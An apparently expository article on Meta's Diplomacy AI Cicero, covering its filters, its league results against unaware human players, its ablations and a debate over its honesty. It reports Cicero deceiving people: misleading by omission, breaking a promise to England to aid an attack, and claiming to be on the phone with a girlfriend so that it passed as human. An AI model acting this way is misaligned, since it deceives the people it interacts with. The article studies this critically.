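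The filter could not guarantee secrecy because it removed only three of the eight drafts. If four revealed the attack and the filter ranked them all at the bottom, one would still survive, and Cicero would have a one-in-five chance of choosing it. The second filter also tended to screen out outright denials, since a draft that denied a planned attack would make the attack look less likely. Together, the two filters favoured messages that neither announced nor denied an attack. Cicero could therefore mislead its target by omission, even when every sentence it wrote was true.

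Leaking its plans may have hurt Cicero less than the team feared. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* quotes an email in which Goff says that as Cicero became more truthful, it became more likely to give away its attacks, yet performed better. Goff gives no figures in the quoted passage, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from honesty. The experts' preference for filtered messages is also only indirect evidence that the filter won Cicero more points.

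### Simple rules and timing

Cicero also applied a set of fixed rules. The team measured how often they rejected drafts in a sample of 1,330 from the first 15 official games:

- **Short messages (10.0%).** Cicero rejected a draft of fewer than 20 characters if it would open the turn's conversation with that player or follow another short message to them. One dull message tended to lead to more.
- **Repetition (3.8%).** It could not send the same message twice in a turn.
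- **Ungrounded topics (0.8%).** About 100 blocked words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", kept it off subjects about which it had no information.
- **Offensive or rude language (0.3%).** Standard toxicity classifiers were unsuitable because "Let's attack France" is normal in Diplomacy. The team started with an existing list of offensive words and added insults found in the human messages. It found more by giving the dialogue model openings such as "He's such a..." to complete.

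Most of the remaining rejections involved formatting problems or possible personal information. Altogether, 84.5% of the sampled drafts passed these rules.

Before drafting a message, Cicero decided whether to write to a player at all. A scheduler trained on human games estimated the probability that a person in Cicero's place would send nothing more that turn, and Cicero wrote if this probability was below 75%. The team chose that threshold using 59 situations in which people had judged whether a message needed a reply. The scheduler's decisions matched theirs in 92% of these situations.

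The scheduler could also predict how long to wait, but the training data did not record when turns began or ended, and the scheduler's predicted times were often too close to the deadline or past it. Cicero instead waited 15 seconds, or longer if it needed more time to plan and write the message.

Copying the average player would have made Cicero send too few messages. The top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average. The scheduler also had no access to the intents, so it might not prompt a message when a plan needed discussion. The team therefore added two rules. In the first two game-years, Cicero tried to write to every player at the start of each turn. After that, it tried to contact any player whose part in its initial plan involved support, a convoy or a joint attack. The second rule applied on about two thirds of later turns but accounted for less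 than about 16% of the messages Cicero sent on those turns.

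## Forty games against people: skill, language and honesty

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Meta's team entered Cicero in 40 games of a blitz league on webDiplomacy.net. It faced 82 people, six in each game, and sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero had an average score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and that it came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

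The league included an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, which Cicero won. Participants could play up to six games each and were ranked on their best three. This favored frequent players, who could drop more of their bad results. Only six of the 21 played at least five games.

### Playing without telling people

The site told its users that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI agents. Nobody told the league's players that Cicero was in their game, and they could not see each other's usernames while playing.

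Brown and colleagues give two reasons for not telling players that Cicero was in their games. They wanted to find out whether it could pass as human, and they expected players who knew about it to favor it or gang up on it. In the team's earlier no-press experiments, several players had said they tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. After the league experiment ended, the team told all the participants about Cicero, asked for their consent to publish the conversations and offered them ways to contact the researchers.

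No player sent a message during the 40 games indicating that they thought they were dealing with an AI. One player wrote in a post-game chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but this did not lead others to detect Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that it went unnoticed partly because players were under time pressure and because people sometimes make similar mistakes. Nobody had asked the players to look for an AI, so this was an easier test than if they had been looking for one.

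### What "human level" meant

The comparison with the human average sounds more impressive than it is, because scores add up to 100% and a high score for Cicero lowers the average of the other players. When Cicero scored 25.8%, its six opponents had to average (100 − 25.8) / 6, or 12.4%. Cicero's score was 1.8 times an even share of one-seventh.

Brown and colleagues list every participant's average score and number of games, so readers can check the ranking. Cicero was 10th of 83. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game, and a single good game is weak evidence of skill. Without the 37 people who played once, Cicero ranks 4th of 46, which is the "top 10%" in Meta's claim. The three people still ahead of it averaged 35% over 11 games, 30% over four and 28% over two.

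The same list shows that regular players scored higher than occasional ones. Weighted by games played, the 18 people with at least five games averaged 14.4%, while everyone else averaged 10.0%. Some of Cicero's points therefore came from weaker play by occasional players, but Cicero also did much better than the typical regular player.

Bakhtin and colleagues give no margin of error for the league score, but one of their simulations allows a rough estimate. In it, a weakened version of Cicero happened to average the same 25.8% over 280 games against AI agents, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Over 40 games, the error would be √7 times as large, or about four points. That is small enough to show that Cicero was better than an average participant, but too large to rank it against the best regulars, whose averages are even less certain because they played far fewer games.

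The format also helped Cicero. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, writing in Communications of the ACM, argued that five-minute turns favor computers because they leave less room for negotiation, and that people might still dominate in longer games. Bakhtin and colleagues agree that longer negotiations could be harder for Cicero, since players usually discuss more detailed plans in them. Marcus and Davis called the results "genuinely impressive" but judged that Cicero was not near world-champion level.

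Zvi Mowshowitz, who has played Diplomacy online, makes a broader version of this argument in *On the Diplomacy AI*. Because games stopped after 1908, betrayed players had little time to take revenge, and many people adjusted too late as the end approached. Anonymity also kept opponents from learning how Cicero behaved and using that against it. Mowshowitz would not expect Cicero to do well at a world championship with full-length turns.

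This assessment rests partly on a filmed game between one person and six copies of Cicero. The person started badly but recovered after asking what a bot would do in each position. Cicero rarely punished a betrayal later in the game, so betraying it carried little risk. Andrew Goff, the Diplomacy champion on Meta's team, sees the same trait as a strength. Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes him as saying that many people soften their approach or start seeking revenge, and that Cicero never does. Both views could be right, since ignoring grudges saves effort but invites attacks once opponents know about it.

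Mowshowitz also called Cicero's tactics mediocre and its strategy "lousy", but this judgement fits the evidence less well. According to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, Mowshowitz later qualified it after one of Cicero's authors pointed out that the engine had won a no-press tournament.

### Whether the messages helped

Cicero might have done well mainly because of its moves, with its messages adding little. To test this, Brown and colleagues counted coordinated support moves in the league games, where Cicero supported another player's move, or another player supported Cicero's, and the supported move was played. They also worked out which orders Cicero would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had written to it.

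| Orders | Coordinated support moves per game |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus, which ignores all messages | 1.6 |
| Cicero, before the turn's conversations | 2.1 |
| Cicero, after the turn's conversations | 2.6 |
| Human players | 3.5 |

Talking added about one coordinated move every two games and closed roughly a third of the gap between Cicero's initial plans and human play. This is direct evidence that conversations with people changed what happened on the board, but it does not show how many points the extra coordination was worth.

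The team measured points only in simulations, by putting one altered Cicero among six copies of another agent. Each result below comes from 280 games and has a standard error of one to two points, except the 14.3% for seven identical agents, which is true by definition.

| Version of Cicero | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.0% | 14.3% |
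| No intents and no filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| No nonsense filters | 35.8% | not tested |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Sends no messages and ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |

Against the imitation agents, Cicero scored much lower when it sent no messages, but the quality of its messages made no visible difference. Experts had rated its messages clearly better with the intents and filters, yet removing them did not lower the score. Removing them may even have raised it, because fewer filters let more messages through. Brown and colleagues explain that in human games, players who exchange many friendly messages also tend to treat each other well. The imitation agents had learned this correlation, so any talkative agent could exploit them.

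Copies of Cicero were much harder to sway. Sending them more messages had a negligible effect, but a version that neither sent nor read messages lost about four points.

People probably fall between these two kinds of opponent. Mowshowitz writes that online players take long, detailed messages as a sign of a lasting alliance and sudden curtness as a warning of attack. An agent that can write at length to all six opponents therefore has an advantage, even if its arguments are ordinary. The league version of Cicero used the same rule for frequent messages as the talkative version in the table. There is no experiment in which a silent Cicero, or one without intents, plays against people.

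In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), outside researchers Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran a similar test in 180 games among seven copies of Cicero. Only three of the copies could send messages. In a third of the games these three wrote normally, in another third they could send only messages about moves, and in the rest they sent random messages taken from old games.

Messages about moves only, the best of these conditions, yielded 0.2 more supply centres than random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France rather than Russia yielded 2.8 more. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that tactics drive Cicero's performance. Their result is convincing for games among Ciceros, but it is weak evidence about Cicero's effect on people, because Meta's own simulations had already found that Cicero responds little to what other agents write.

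### Games in which people knew about the AI

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with players they recruited from Diplomacy forums and paid at least $70 per game. Turns lasted ten minutes, and the players knew they would face a computer. Before each negotiation, the players entered their planned orders. They then marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie.

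Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which Wongkamjan and colleagues take as a strong sign of "super-human strategy". But only two to four people played in each seven-player game, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats (59%), so it would be expected to win about 14 games if all the players were equally good. It would win 20 or more by chance only about 1% of the time. Cicero was therefore probably stronger than these players, but by less than the 20 wins suggest. The researchers also do not explain what counted as a win.

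Their count of supply centres avoids the problem with seats. On average, Cicero finished with more centres than people did with each of the seven powers. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and Turkey (6.9 against 1.1), and close to zero for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

The players also guessed which of their opponents were Cicero. Their average F-score, which combines how many Ciceros they found with how many of their guesses were right, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. The rise suggests that players learned something during the game, but the final score is not good evidence for the researchers' conclusion that people can reliably identify Cicero. About two thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero, so if the score measures success at finding Ciceros, someone who labelled every opponent as Cicero would also get about 0.8.

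The researchers measured persuasion by counting how often a player adopted a suggested order that was not in their original plan. Attempts to persuade made up about 8% of people's messages and about 8% of Cicero's.

| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

So people were about twice as persuasive as Cicero when dealing with other people. Some of this gap may be due to players distrusting Cicero because they knew it was an AI, rather than to worse arguments. The league's players had no such reason for distrust.

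The players distrusted Cicero more than they distrusted each other, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They also reported lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to each other. Yet Cicero broke commitments less often than the players did. A program that compared messages with final orders found broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other.

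These rates are rough because only about half of the cases flagged by the program were real, and the program could not detect a false promise of alliance that mentioned no particular move.

### Three kinds of honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues call Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". A player can be honest by writing messages that match their current plan, by keeping promises, or by telling the truth about themselves. Meta designed Cicero for the first of these. Mike Lewis, one of its authors, wrote in a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", but that it sometimes changed its plans.

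Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *AI Deception* after looking through the published game transcripts. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, a definition that does not require an AI to have intentions. By that definition, a series of messages can be deceptive even if each one was accurate when Cicero sent it.

Park and colleagues' strongest case comes from a league game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany on an attack in the North Sea, then promised to help England defend itself there. Once England was relying on this promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call the broken promise premeditated deception because Cicero had already planned the attack when it made the promise, so a later change of mind could not explain it.

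The transcript does not quite prove that. Cicero recalculated its plan after every message, so it could have dropped the attack while writing to England and returned to it afterwards. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds this technically possible but absurd as a defence, since England was misled either way. Cicero's design allows two other explanations. The filter for contradictions missed about a third of them in Meta's test, so the promise may never have matched the plan. Separate machines handled the conversations with England and Germany, and may briefly have worked from different plans. Only the intents behind the messages could show which explanation is right.

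The other broken agreements are easier to explain as changes of plan. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to betray it. Neither case shows that Cicero was already planning to attack when it made the agreement.

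Nothing in Cicero's design made it keep its promises, and its planning didn't account for the trust it would lose by breaking them. In *Meta AI announces Cicero*, a LessWrong discussion, the writer Gwern argues more generally that honesty is a property of a whole system, and that parts that are each honest can together produce deception.

In an interview quoted in the same discussion, Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, says that most elite players avoid lying because their reputations carry over to the next tournament. Cicero played in an anonymous league, where a broken promise had no consequences beyond the current game.

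Park told Courthouse News that Cicero had become "a master of deception". The transcripts show that Cicero deceived people, but because they are selected cases, they cannot show how often. In the only available comparison with people, by Wongkamjan and colleagues, Cicero broke fewer commitments than its opponents did.

One last case had nothing to do with moves, so a change of plan cannot explain it. Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes during a game, and when it returned, a player asked where it had been. Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The accurate answer would have revealed that it was an AI, and Park and colleagues suggest that the reply may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. The reply is also what a model trained on human chat would be likely to produce, since an intent contains only orders and the model therefore had no information about the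 absence.
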